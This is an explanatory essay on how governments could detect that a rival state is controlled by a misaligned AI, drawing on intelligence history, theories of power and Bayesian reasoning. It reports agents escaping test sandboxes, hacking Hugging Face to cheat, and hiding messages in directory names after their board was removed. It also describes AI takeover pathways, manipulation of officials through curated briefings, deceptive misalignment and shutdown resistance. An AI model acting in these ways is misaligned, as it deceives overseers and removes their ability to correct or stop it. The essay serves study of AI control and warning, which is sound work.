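# How foreign governments could recognize that a rival state has fallen under AI control

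## The scenario and how governments watch each other

A state falls under AI control when a misaligned AI system determines its main decisions, regardless of who formally holds office. A misaligned system pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. The president, the ministries and the general staff could all remain in place. Some officials might be collaborating with the system, some might be acting under threat, and some might sincerely believe that they still make the decisions. Foreign governments would still deal with the same people through the same embassies, and would have to discover for themselves that an AI system was determining the state's decisions.

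Recognizing that a rival is under AI control would matter because governments deal with each other based on assumptions about human leaders. Deterrence depends on those leaders fearing death, defeat or the loss of office, and a treaty depends on its signatory being able to bind the state. A government that did not know an AI controlled its rival would keep directing threats and offers at people with no power to act on them.

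Little research addresses this problem directly. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) describes degrees of "loss of control", broadly the situation in which humans can no longer direct or stop an AI system, and offers policymakers tools for preparing. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) examines emergency planning for the same danger. How one government would recognize that another had lost control is a different question that draws as much on the history of intelligence as on computer science.

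### Misaligned AI

Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing its goals line by line. Over a very large number of attempts, the training process scores what the system does and adjusts it to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The system ends up with whatever tendencies earned high scores, and these can differ from what the developers intended. For example, a system scored on passing software tests may learn to write good software, or it may learn to tamper with the tests. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it requires only a gap between what the developers measured and what they wanted, not malice or consciousness.

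An AI agent with a bad goal can do more harm than a chatbot, because it can run programs, send messages and use passwords as well as give bad answers. Rickli and Knappe (2026), in *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI*, describe agents as systems that pursue complex goals, and interact with one another, with minimal human supervision. Many different goals would give such a system a reason to avoid being switched off or retrained, since either would prevent it from achieving its goal. Developers' methods for alignment, which means making systems pursue the intended goals, are unreliable. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, called reliable alignment an open scientific problem in a July commentary on an incident at OpenAI, described below (CNAS, 2026).

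### How a system might come to direct one state

No AI takeover of a government is known to have happened, so any account of how one would unfold is conjecture based on how institutions already adopt software. It would begin with an ordinary decision by ministries to give their staff a capable AI system, trained by a company in the country or bought by the government, to summarize reports, draft orders and check budgets. Because the system does this well, the ministries would stop hiring people for this work. After a few years, a minister who dislikes the system's recommendation would have nobody left who can prepare another.

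Nothing hostile needs to have happened by this point, and an outside observer would see only a government modernizing itself. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American research organization, expects loss of control to arrive in roughly this way. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, its February 2026 study of warning signs, says it would most likely emerge gradually, as models gained influence over social, economic and decision-making domains. At level 5 of the study's severity scale, corrective measures no longer work.

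A government that relies on an AI comes closer to being controlled by it when the AI gains a hold on the things that let the government enforce its will, such as information, the security forces and infrastructure. A hold on information is the easiest to imagine. A head of government reads perhaps a few dozen pages a day out of the many thousands that the state produces, so a system that selects those pages can shape a decision without forging anything. The security forces are harder to control, but they also rely on software for duty rosters, personnel files, surveillance feeds and encrypted orders. A system with access to all of these could identify the officers most likely to object and recommend their transfer. An AI that controlled infrastructure could coerce people without soldiers, for example by cutting the power to a city. RAND, an American policy research organization, has published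 a scenario in which an AI controls robots, drones and the control systems of critical infrastructure.

These holds would reinforce one another. A colonel who suspected something would have to tell somebody, probably over a channel the system monitors, and the superior who received the warning would check it against briefings the system had written.

There is good reason to doubt that a takeover would go so smoothly. Bureaucracies are divided, and their agencies guard their authority from one another. Agencies buy different systems from different suppliers, some armed forces keep their most dangerous weapons off ordinary networks, and officials leak information. A takeover would have to succeed in many separate places without a conspicuous failure in any of them, so a slow or partial capture is more plausible than a sudden and complete one. This also suggests that some states are more exposed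 than others, because an AI system would have fewer people to deceive where a handful of offices decide everything and nobody may question their orders.

### Why it might stop at the border

An AI system that took over one government would face several obstacles to taking over others, at least for a time. Police, prisons and power stations give control only over the territory they serve. Other states have their own armies, some with nuclear weapons, and their own AI systems, which a foreign system would have to subvert separately. Advanced computer chips come through supply chains that cross many borders, so a captured state might depend for years on trade with countries the system did not control. A system that understood this would have a reason to be patient, because open expansion would alarm other countries, while a state that seemed normal could keep buying chips and signing agreements.

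None of these obstacles is permanent. If many governments use copies of one model, the flaw that led to one government's capture may also be present in the others' copies, and software crosses borders far more easily than troops do. The period when only one state has been captured is therefore best understood as a stage, of unknown length, in which the rest of the world still has the means to respond.

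During that stage, foreign governments would be the main remaining check. Courts, legislatures, newspapers and armies normally restrain a country's rulers from within, but an AI system that had gained effective control would have outmaneuvered or disabled them. Other states would still have intelligence services, economies and armed forces that the system did not run. They could withhold chips, isolate networks, shelter defectors or prepare for war if they knew that an AI controlled the rival state.

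### What had happened by late 2026

During the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed that their own agents had got out of test environments and into other organizations' computers. In the best-documented case, OpenAI was measuring how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could attack computer systems. It ran them in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access, and had disabled some of their usual safeguards to see their full ability. Starting on July 8, agents exploited a flaw in the server that supplied them with software packages and reached the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to their test. To cheat, they used login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, along with flaws in the company's systems, to run code on 41 of its production server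 workers and download four private code repositories. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the intrusion on July 21 and concluded that the models had been fixated on a narrow goal.

The warning signs went back to May, when agents in separate training runs began leaving one another notes on the package server, at first to ask for missing files. The notes grew into a message board. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) recounted that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and that the staff on call traced the activity to agents using the board but decided the test could continue. In its technical report, OpenAI acknowledged that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood how significant the agents' communications were. After the company took the compromised server offline in early July and tightened access, agents built a second board on another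 instance of the same software by hiding messages in directory names.

OpenAI owned the machines and kept the records, but it still took weeks to understand what its agents were doing. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an AI agent had broken in, three days before OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own side. On July 20, OpenAI told Hugging Face that the break-in and this activity were probably connected. The outsider saw the effects before the owner did but needed the owner's help to establish where they came from, and a government investigating a rival under AI control could not expect such help.

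ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) reported that Anthropic, another leading American developer, made a disclosure similar to OpenAI's at the end of July. A week later, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* described a British safety evaluation in which agents running on models from both companies took unauthorized actions online.

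The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI studied the Hugging Face case in its September 2026 brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The panel found that greater capability can help misaligned systems find loopholes and conceal what they do. It gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control, but cautioned that stopping the agents in this case did not show that humans would keep control of more capable ones. It also observed that no single company or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. This limitation is greater for governments that do not share what they know.

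In the autumn Ben Hayum, Janet Egan and Caleb Withers took the argument further in CNAS's *Sovereign Agents: The Pathway to Irreversible Loss of Control*. *Guilty On Two Counts* (Hermes, 2026), an AI-written blog post, summarizes their central distinction between persistent and sovereign agents. Both operate outside human control, but a persistent agent still pursues a fixed task, as the agents in the Hugging Face case did, while a sovereign agent pursues its own survival indefinitely. A sovereign agent must at least be able to keep itself running on some computer and revise its own goals. It would be more formidable if it could also acquire resources, multiply, coordinate with other agents, resist shutdown and improve itself. According to the same summary, Hayum, Egan and Withers think such agents will be possible soon if they are not already.

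*Sovereign Agents* is about software at large, but its list helps explain why a state would be worth capturing. Such an agent has to steal or rent computers and hide from anyone able to switch them off. An agent that directed a state would have formally legal control of data centers, tax revenue and a police force to guard the power supply.

Nobody has shown that a misaligned AI controls any state today, but a well-hidden takeover would also leave no evidence. Still, the agents of 2026 were only trying to get test answers, and they lost their access once staff understood what was happening. Running a ministry for years against its minister's wishes would be much harder.

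### How governments learn about rivals

Intelligence services have tried for decades to learn who makes which decisions in countries that keep this secret. They classify their methods by how they get the information, and each method misses different things.

Human sources are people inside the rival state who pass on its secrets. A well-placed official can report who spoke in a closed meeting and whose opinion prevailed, which overhead imagery cannot show. Such people are rare, take years to recruit, and may be lying, guessing or working for the other side. In a captured state, even an honest official could pass on false information that the AI system had given to the official and all their colleagues.

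Signals intelligence, the interception of communications, lets an intelligence service overhear officials without their knowledge. In the late 1960s, American eavesdroppers in Moscow intercepted calls from the radio-telephones in Soviet leaders' cars and heard the leaders' gossip along with some of their official business. Encryption now protects much of the content of communications, but who contacts whom, and when, often remains visible. Interception works best when people have to talk to one another to make decisions. If an AI system made its decisions inside a single data center, a foreign service might be able to intercept only the resulting orders.

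Satellites are good for counting tanks, ships, building sites, power lines and the cooling equipment of large data centers in places foreigners may not enter. They cannot show who ordered a building or why, and a government that knows when they pass overhead can schedule activity to avoid being seen. India prepared its 1998 nuclear tests largely at night and surprised the United States. It had learned what to hide when American officials showed it satellite pictures of earlier preparations in 1995.

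Newspapers, speeches, trade figures, job advertisements, procurement notices and commercial satellite images are open sources, which anyone may lawfully obtain. They are cheap and plentiful, and a government can show them to allies without exposing an informant. In a closed regime, which keeps its internal politics secret, the authorities write much of this material themselves. A capable AI could do all of that writing, in any quantity and in a consistent voice.

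Diplomats can observe officials in person. An ambassador can ask a minister an unexpected question, notice that an old acquaintance has become evasive, or find that a counterpart who used to settle small matters on the spot now refers everything to a superior. However, the host government chooses whom diplomats meet, and a minister may become evasive for ordinary reasons, such as having a new boss.

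All of this is collection, or gathering facts. Analysis, or judging what the facts mean, fails in different ways. In September 1962 American intelligence agencies had refugee reports, many of them false, of missiles arriving in Cuba. They judged in a formal estimate that the Soviet Union was unlikely to base nuclear missiles there because that would depart from its past practice. Their reasoning about Soviet intentions was wrong. On October 14 a U-2 spy plane photographed the launch sites, and analysts identified the weapons with the help of technical manuals from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for Britain and the United States.

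AI control of a government would be harder to identify than a missile, because photographs can't show who makes decisions. Analysts could identify a missile within days by checking its length and support vehicles in a photograph against a manual. If intelligence collectors reported that a minister had vanished, that a data center had doubled in size or that orders now went out at three in the morning, analysts would still have to infer whether a person or an AI was making the decisions, with no confirmed earlier case for comparison.

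## What it means for an AI to control a state

A misaligned AI has captured a state when it has effective control of the state's main decisions, meaning that the AI's choice prevails when others in the state want something else. The main decisions are those about force, money and people, such as whether to go to war, how to spend the budget, who commands the army and which AI systems the state may run. Control of minor decisions, such as bus timetables across the country, would not be enough. An AI that chose the generals would probably have captured the state, because it could use them to win later disputes about everything else.

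Here, an AI "wants" or "prefers" an outcome if its behavior reliably pushes toward that outcome even when people put obstacles in the way. For example, a chess program prefers to win in this sense.

### Advice and delegation

Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, said in August 2025 that he often asked the chatbots ChatGPT and Le Chat for a second opinion. Such advice can change a decision without giving the chatbot control, as long as the leader can compare it with other advice and reject it. Comparing and rejecting advice becomes harder when everyone involved in a decision relies on the same AI. Albania plans to give AI assistants to 83 members of its 140-seat parliament. According to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, the assistants will transcribe sessions, brief members on proceedings they missed and suggest responses during debates. A member who missed a session could then rely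 on the same software to learn what happened and what to say about it.

A government delegates when it lets software decide a whole class of cases. Australia did so with Robodebt, a scheme that compared welfare recipients' reported earnings with averages from tax records and automatically sent debt notices, many of them wrong. The scheme ran at full scale for about three years. After the government conceded in court in November 2019 that one such debt was unlawful, it agreed to repay about 470,000 of them. Despite these errors, ministers could still turn the software off.

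Albania has gone further than any other country in giving software a formal title. Diella started in January 2025 as a chatbot on the government's online services portal, and that September Prime Minister Edi Rama made it a cabinet minister. IntelliNews' *Albania names world's first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet* reported that Rama promised to gradually transfer public procurement decisions to Diella to eliminate opportunities for bribery. Opposition lawmakers disrupted the debate until the speaker cut it short after 25 minutes, and then boycotted the vote. The cabinet's program still passed with 82 votes (Fortune, 2025).

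More than a year later, most of Diella's power was still only planned. On November 10, 2026, 24 Orë's *“IA do të jetë ndryshim loje”, Rama nga Parisi* reported that Rama was aiming for procurement run entirely by AI. A week later he presented a more modest design. According to the government Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama said that Albania was ready to start building the new electronic procurement system. Diella will supervise the drafting of technical specifications, the calculation of price ceilings and the evaluation of bids. It will also keep a file on each business, drawing on more than 40 public registers, but decision-making "will remain human". *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (Kokonozi, 2026) reported the same day that a second virtual assistant, Gjon, will soon join Diella.

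Diella therefore has a public title but little visible authority, and an AI that had captured a state might have no title at all. The case also shows that humans can benefit from pretending that a machine is in charge. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, mentions the worry that political avatars could become scapegoats for unpopular decisions. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors have accused senior officials at the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders in favor of a criminal group, although Diella's own development was not among those tenders. If Diella ever favored the wrong bidder, an outsider would first have to ask whether someone who maintains it had instructed it to.

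### A ruler whose AI obeys

In an AI-enabled coup, a person or small group seizes power using AI systems that obey them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, starts from the fact that even dictators need other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and civil servants can refuse to carry out orders. Sufficiently capable AI systems could replace both, so a ruler would no longer need their consent.

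Forethought describes several ways this could happen. A head of state could insist that military robots put presidential orders first, so they would obey even illegal ones. The chief executive of an AI company could order its AI workforce to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to the executive, and each generation could pass that loyalty to the next, including to systems the army bought. A small group could also keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan a coup, design weapons or hack into the army's machines.

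After such a coup, the country might look very much like a captured state to observers abroad, since machines would have replaced many of the people who used to run it. But a human would still be making the decisions, so other governments could use many of the threats and offers they already use with dictators.

A coup carried out with an AI's help could turn into capture by the AI if the system is deceptively misaligned, meaning that it behaves as its users intend until it has an opportunity to pursue a different goal. Forethought thinks such a coup might well succeed for a time, until the AI took power for itself. Before that, nearly every step would serve both the dictator and the AI, because both would benefit from disarming the army and closing the courts. The state would be captured once the dictator could no longer overrule the AI, which might be long before the dictator tried to.

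### A drift that nobody directs

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose control of a state without any AI seizing it. They argue that states serve their citizens partly because citizens vote and partly because states need them to work, pay taxes and fight. Even autocrats need some cooperation. If AI systems did the work, a state could fund itself mainly by taxing AI profits and would have little reason to give its citizens a say. Officials and companies that kept humans in their decisions would lose to competitors that did not. This could happen without anyone planning it and without AI systems seeking power together.

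*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a risk taxonomy, likewise attributes gradual loss of control to many interacting systems rather than to a single agent or defining event. Replacing any one AI in a drifting state would change little, because competition would push its replacement in the same direction, whereas replacing the AI that directed a captured state would change the state's policy.

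Drift would also leave fewer outsiders able to help. Kulveit and colleagues expect disempowerment to be global, so a government that noticed it in a rival would probably be partly disempowered itself. But *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress, which a war or a chip shortage could prevent. Even a shorter period of drift would matter, because ministries that had forgotten how to work without AI would be easier for a misaligned system to capture.

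### Dahl's test

*Albania's AI Turn* (Hasanaliaj, 2026) asks who is in charge when algorithms shape decisions. American social scientists argued about a similar question in the 1950s, when several claimed that a small elite secretly ran American cities or the whole country. The political scientist Robert Dahl thought they had shown only who was rich, well connected or reputed to be powerful.

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), Dahl proposed that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. He expressed this as a difference between two probabilities. Let p₁ be the probability that B does something when A acts to bring it about, and p₂ the probability that B does it when A does not act. The amount of A's power over B in that matter is then

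M = p₁ − p₂.

Suppose a defense minister would sign a contract with a probability of 0.9 if the ministry's AI recommended it, and 0.3 if the AI made no recommendation. The AI's power over that decision is the difference, 0.6. If the probability were 0.9 in either case, the AI would have no power over the decision.

A high rate of agreement is therefore weak evidence of control. Dahl ran into this problem when he tried to rank United States senators by influence, using their votes and the Senate's decisions. A senator who guessed how the majority would vote and then joined it would rank near the top while influencing nobody. Dahl called such a senator a chameleon. An AI that accurately predicted what a minister wanted and recommended exactly that would likewise have a high rate of agreement without influencing the minister.

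Robert Dahl's *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model* (1958) proposed a test for whether an elite rules. A researcher must identify a definite group, find a fair sample of important decisions on which its preferences ran against those of other groups, and show that its preferences regularly prevailed. Dahl later applied this approach to decisions about urban redevelopment, schools and party nominations in New Haven, Connecticut. He found that few of the people who were influential in one field had much influence in another.

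To apply the test to a state they suspect has been captured, analysts would look for important decisions on which the AI and the office-holders wanted different things. Speeches, careers and past votes would often show what the office-holders wanted. The AI's preferences would be much harder to establish, since outsiders might not know its goal. But an AI with almost any goal would have reason to resist being switched off, so some of the most useful decisions to study would be those about the AI itself, such as whether to let inspectors examine it or a competitor replace it.

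Dahl also warned against theories that no evidence could refute. If a city's visible leaders do not seem to form a ruling elite, a believer can say that hidden leaders stand behind them, and if those do not rule either, that others stand behind them. The suspicion that an AI secretly runs a government can easily become such a theory. Analysts who hold it should be able to name in advance a decision that would count against it.

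### Lukes's objection

Dahl's 1958 test depends on disagreement, which a powerful group may be able to prevent. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in 1962 that power can also keep an issue from coming up for decision. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), the British political theorist Steven Lukes went further and argued that the most effective way to exercise power is to shape people's wants and beliefs so that they accept an arrangement that harms them.

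One of his examples came from Matthew Crenson's study of air pollution in two neighboring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago passed pollution controls in 1949, but Gary, whose prosperity depended on U.S. Steel, waited until 1962. Crenson concluded that the company's reputation for power had kept the issue off Gary's agenda for years, though the company had done very little openly. A researcher who looked for wins and losses in the city council would have found almost none.

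The objection is especially serious when office-holders get their information and advice from the AI. A finance minister, for example, might intend to cut spending on data centers. For six months the AI prepares the minister's briefings. Every figure in them is accurate, but reports about foreign competitors come first and those about electricity prices are in an annex. The minister then proposes an increase, defends it well in cabinet and sincerely believes in it. Dahl's decision test would show no conflict. His 1957 formula is better in principle because it compares what the minister did with what the minister would otherwise have done, but nobody observed the alternative.

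Lukes's approach has to distinguish domination from ordinary persuasion, because other people shape everyone's beliefs. A minister who changes position on the advice of human economists is usually just well advised. To draw the distinction, Lukes appealed to people's real interests, roughly what they would want if they could choose freely. Critics replied that a researcher can attribute whatever interests suit the theory. Lukes answered that researchers can look at how people behave when power over them weakens. If people quickly start to demand something else, that power probably produced their earlier contentment.

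A government could run a small version of this experiment by giving the minister a few weeks with advisers who did not use the AI. If the minister still wanted the data centers, the AI's briefings had probably been sound. If the minister changed course, somebody would need to find out whether the AI had chosen its material to serve its own goal or the new advisers were worse.

### Could the humans switch it off?

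A second test, which avoids some of these difficulties, is whether the office-holders could overrule the system or switch it off if they tried. This test applies even when everyone agrees and nobody is trying to do either.

To shut the system off and keep it off, the office-holders would need a reason to act, which may depend on information that the system does not select. They would have to plan without the system finding out and interfering, and get their orders to the people who run the machines. Those people would have to obey, and the state would then have to keep working well enough that nobody rushed to turn the system back on. Failure at any step could keep the AI in place. A red button in the president's office would be of little use if the technicians at the data center checked every unusual order with the AI. Stopping a system once may not be enough, either. When OpenAI took its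 agents' message board offline in July 2026, the agents built another.

An AI controls a state only if its preferences prevail in the state's decisions and the state cannot switch it off. Modern states cannot do without electricity for long, but the grid does not control them because it has no preferences about foreign policy. An AI whose advice was always followed would not control a state either if its users could promptly dismiss it. Weaker degrees of AI influence fall short of capture because they lack at least one of these conditions.

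| Degree | When the AI and office-holders disagree | If office-holders try to remove the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Office-holders decide | They stop consulting it, at little cost |
| Delegation | The AI settles routine cases, and office-holders can reverse them | They take the work back after some delay |
| Dependence | The AI usually prevails because nobody can prepare an alternative | They can succeed, but only by accepting serious disruption |
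| Capture | The AI prevails on the main decisions | They fail |

An AI may control some parts of a state more than others. It might control a navy's purchasing but not the courts or newspapers, which would be serious but would leave people able to fight back. The line between dependence and capture is also blurred. If removing the system would leave hospitals without power for a month, a government able to remove it might still never dare to. An AI that deliberately made its removal this harmful would be coercing the government, and for practical purposes the state would be captured.

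The second test is hard to carry out safely. A real attempt to switch the system off could provoke it, and a small trial might prove nothing, because a patient AI could comply on minor matters to seem obedient. A convincing trial would have to involve something the AI had a strong reason to resist.

### Hard cases

The person who holds an office has not always been the one in control. On October 2, 1919, President Woodrow Wilson had a severe stroke that paralyzed his left side. For months his wife, Edith, and his doctor, Cary Grayson, kept most visitors away and concealed how ill he was. In her memoir, Edith Wilson insisted that she never made a decision on public affairs, only on which matters were important enough to put before her husband and when to do so.

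By Dahl's test, Edith Wilson did not rule. Her husband wanted the Senate to approve the Treaty of Versailles without the reservations that its Republican leader, Henry Cabot Lodge, had attached. By her own account, she begged him to accept them. He refused and told Democratic senators to vote against the treaty with the reservations, and it failed on November 19. In February 1920 he also forced out his secretary of state, Robert Lansing, who had been calling cabinet meetings without him. On both questions Wilson's choice prevailed, even though he was sick. Lukes's objection still applies, because nobody can know what Wilson would have decided about the papers that never reached him, and the main evidence of Edith Wilson's restraint is her own account. An AI that chose what a head of government read would have the same power to keep matters from them.

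The Portuguese dictator António de Oliveira Salazar is an easier case to judge. He injured his head in August 1968 and had a stroke the following month, and President Américo Tomás replaced him with Marcelo Caetano. Salazar unexpectedly recovered enough to talk and receive visitors, and until his death in July 1970 the people around him reportedly let him believe that he still governed. Ministers visited him as if to discuss business, and in a 1969 interview with the French newspaper *L'Aurore* he spoke as though he were still in charge.

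Salazar's preferences no longer decided anything, and he could not have dismissed Caetano. If he did believe that he was in power, his sincerity was no evidence of who governed Portugal. Foreign governments knew that Caetano was in charge because he had taken office publicly. In a captured state, they could still be meeting the person whom the courtiers had deceived.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, gives a fictional example of an AI gaining control of a state. In its "race" ending, staff at the leading American AI company find evidence that its best system, Agent-4, is misaligned. Because China is close behind, the committee that oversees the company votes to keep using Agent-4, which then designs a successor, Agent-5, to share its goals. Agent-5 gives such good advice to officials and executives that they come to depend on it, and it quietly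 reduces the influence of those who still have doubts. It later makes a deal with China's leading AI, which is also misaligned. In 2030 their joint successor kills nearly all of humanity with biological weapons.

In this story, the United States is not yet a captured state on the day of the committee's vote, because the committee could still stop Agent-4, as it does in the scenario's alternative ending. By 2030 the country is clearly captured, though no coup or ultimatum marks the change. Officials keep their jobs and mostly agree with Agent-5, so looking for disputes they lost to it would turn up little. Under the second test, the capture happens once an attempt to shut Agent-5 down would fail, which is hard to date because nobody in authority makes a serious attempt. The story also leaves little room for foreign rescue, because misaligned systems come to direct both of the strongest states.

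### The president who always agrees

Suppose a president reads an AI's proposals every morning and sincerely agrees with all of them. She can explain each one without notes. In three years she has never refused one, so Dahl's decision test can't show whether the AI controls her, because the test requires cases where the two disagree.

Her agreement could have come about in different ways, and she would feel the same conviction in each. The AI may have studied her speeches and old votes so well that it proposes what she would have chosen herself. It would then be a chameleon, and if she changed her mind about a tax, its proposals would change the next morning. Or the AI may have spent three years choosing what she reads and whom she meets, so that her opinions now suit its goal. A change in that goal would then eventually change her mind.

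Now suppose an old friend visits and shows her, on paper, that a planned data center will leave a province short of water. That evening she orders the ministry to cancel it. If the ministry does so and the project stays canceled, that is good evidence that she still governs, at least on this matter. If the system sent her new evidence the next morning and she changed her mind again, she would only have had good advice, provided the evidence was true and her friend's engineers confirmed it.

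But suppose the evidence is false, the president's order never reaches the site, and her friend can no longer get an appointment. Then she could not have overruled the system, and unless it gained this control overnight, it had already captured the state while she still agreed with everything. An ambassador who had met her the week before would have reported, accurately, that she believed in her policies.

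## How much a single sign should count

A sign helps analysts choose between two explanations only if it is more probable under one than under the other. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of seeing the sign if one explanation is true by the probability of seeing it if the other is true. An ambassador's report that the president sincerely believes in her policies would not help analysts judge whether she or an AI governs. She would seem equally sincere in either case, so the report's likelihood ratio would be about 1.

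### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, which bears the name of the clergyman Thomas Bayes, gives the amount by which a sign should change a belief. Jack Zlotnick, a CIA analyst who took part in the agency's research on the rule, set it out in a simple form. As Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, wrote it,

R = P × L.

New evidence multiplies the odds of one explanation over another by the likelihood ratio, which is how likely the evidence is under the first explanation divided by how likely it is under the second. If troops are twice as likely to move to a border when war is imminent as when it is not, news of such a move doubles the odds that war is imminent.

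A single striking sign can still leave AI control very unlikely. Suppose analysts think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a misaligned AI controls a certain state, or odds of 1 to 999. They then see a sign that is ten times more likely under AI control than under human government, which most analysts would find striking. The odds rise to 10 to 999, a probability of about 1%. A second independent sign of the same strength raises the probability to about 9%, and a third raises it to about 50%.

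The starting probability often comes from a base rate, which is how common something is in general. People tend to ignore base rates. "Biases in Estimating Probabilities", a chapter in CIA veteran Richards Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), gives an example from the Vietnam War. A fighter attacks an American reconnaissance plane at twilight, and the American pilot identifies it as Cambodian. Tests show that the pilot identifies such aircraft correctly 80% of the time, but 85% of the fighters in the area are Vietnamese and the rest are Cambodian. In 100 such encounters, the pilot would correctly identify 12 of the 15 Cambodian fighters, but would also mistake 17 of the 85 Vietnamese fighters for Cambodian ones. Only 12 of the 29 fighters identified as Cambodian, or 41%, would actually be Cambodian.

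Nobody can count past cases of AI control in this way, because none are known. The figure of 1 in 1,000 is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. The same three signs would raise a starting probability of 1 in 100,000 to 1%, and a starting probability of 1 in 100 to 91%. Analysts who disagree this much about the starting probability can still agree about the likelihood ratio of a new sign. In the CIA's research, analysts judged only the ratios, while a computer kept track of the odds.

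Analysts who have spent months imagining a takeover may also start with too high an estimate of its probability. Heuer warned that working out a detailed scenario makes it seem more probable, although each added step makes that scenario less likely. Suppose an AI gains control of the ministries, then the army and then the power grid. If each step has a 70% chance of happening, the chance that all three happen is 34%, and a fourth such step reduces it to 24%. But an AI could take over a state in many ways, and the chance of capture is the total for all of them.

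### Signs that overlap

Analysts can multiply likelihood ratios only when the signs are independent, meaning that, whether or not an AI is in control, seeing one sign does not make another more likely. Suppose a minister vanishes from public view, the ministry cancels its meetings with diplomats, and state newspapers stop quoting the minister. A stroke would explain all three. If the odds of AI control start at 1 to 1,000 and each sign alone would multiply them by 10, analysts who count three signs will put the probability at 50%, when it should be about 1%. If the signs overlap only partly, the first might multiply the odds by 10 and each of the others by only 1.5, for a probability of about 2%.

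A rival explanation can weaken a sign just as much. Zlotnick described a great power that threatens a small neighbor and then moves troops toward the border. The threats have already ruled out the possibility that the great power intends to leave its neighbor alone, so it is either planning to invade or applying severe pressure that stops just short of invasion. It would move troops in either case. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and the troop movements barely change the odds of invasion, though in hindsight they look like clear evidence of it.

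An obvious rival explanation for apparent AI control is an AI-enabled coup, which leaves a human in charge. Suppose each of three signs has a 50% chance of appearing under AI control, a 40% chance after such a coup and a 5% chance under ordinary politics. Let the starting probabilities be 0.1% for AI control, 2% for a coup and 97.9% for ordinary politics. After all three signs appear, the probability of AI control is 8% and that of a coup is 84%. A fourth sign of the same type would raise the probability of AI control to 11%. Analysts would have shown that something was badly wrong without learning whether a person was still in charge. To learn that, they would need signs that are much more likely when the AI disobeys its ruler than when it obeys.

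Unreliable reports also reduce the ratio. If a sign appears in half of captured states and in 5% of others, its likelihood ratio is 10. Suppose informants always report the sign when it appears, but also report it 5% of the time when it is absent. The ratio for a report is then only 5.4. In practice nobody knows the rate of false reports, and analysts' estimates of it depend on what they already believe. Zlotnick gave the example of refugee reports of missiles in Cuba. Analysts who thought the Soviet Union would never do anything so foolish had a reason to doubt those reports.

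Older evidence should also count for less. Proof that humans governed a state in January would be weaker evidence that they still governed it in June, since an AI could have taken over in between.

### Signals, noise and indicator lists

Real signs reach analysts mixed with a lot of irrelevant information. Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962) examined why Japan's attack surprised the United States even though American officials had decoded Japanese cables and followed ship movements. She distinguished signals, which pointed to the attack, from noise, which was wrong or pointed elsewhere. The Los Angeles Times' *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94; wrote Pearl Harbor study* quotes her judgment that "There was as much noise as there were significant sounds." Some reports suggested that Japan would strike Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines. The evidence was also split among agencies, and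 secrecy rules kept some of them from sharing what they had.

More information might not have helped, because it would have brought more noise too. In the book's foreword, the economist Thomas Schelling attributed the danger to "a poverty of expectations", a habit of watching for familiar threats instead of likely ones. In the extreme case, analysts give a threat a probability of exactly zero. Under Bayes' rule, no evidence can then raise it, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. Analysts who have never considered AI control are in nearly the same position, because they would explain each odd event in some other way and never assess the events together.

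One remedy is a list of indicators, which are observable events, chosen in advance, that should be more likely if a feared development is under way. Cynthia Grabo, a senior researcher for the U.S. Watch Committee, an interagency warning body, from 1950 to 1975, wrote a classified handbook on warning in 1972. The later public version, *Anticipating Surprise*, distinguishes an indicator, a step that an adversary is expected to take, from an indication, which is evidence that the adversary is taking it. Grabo drew her indicators from logic, from the adversary's military doctrine, and from its behavior in recent wars and crises. For AI control, only logic is available. A list still commits analysts in advance, so they cannot decide after an event that they had expected it all along. But using a list can also increase the fear that prompted it, as happened in the 1980s with Operation RYAN, the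 Soviet search for signs of a Western nuclear attack.

False alarms soon become a burden when a government watches many countries. Suppose a government applies a list of signs to 30 states, and for each state the list wrongly signals AI control in 5% of years. The government will get 30 × 0.05 = 1.5 false alarms a year, or 15 in a decade. If each state had a 1 in 1,000 chance of capture in any year, one of the 30 would be captured about once in 33 years. Even if the list caught every capture, there would be about 50 false alarms for each true one, so the chance that an alarm was real would be only 2%. Cutting the error rate to 0.5% would reduce false alarms to about one every seven years and raise that chance to 17%, but a list that strict would probably miss some real captures.

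People who hear many false alarms stop listening. According to History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*, earlier warnings of attack had lowered America's guard before Pearl Harbor. Similarly, Israel's commanders thought an Arab attack more likely in May 1973 than in October, when one came. The chief of staff, David Elazar, had wrongly expected an attack in May, and he could no longer persuade his colleagues when he was right in October.

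### Competing hypotheses

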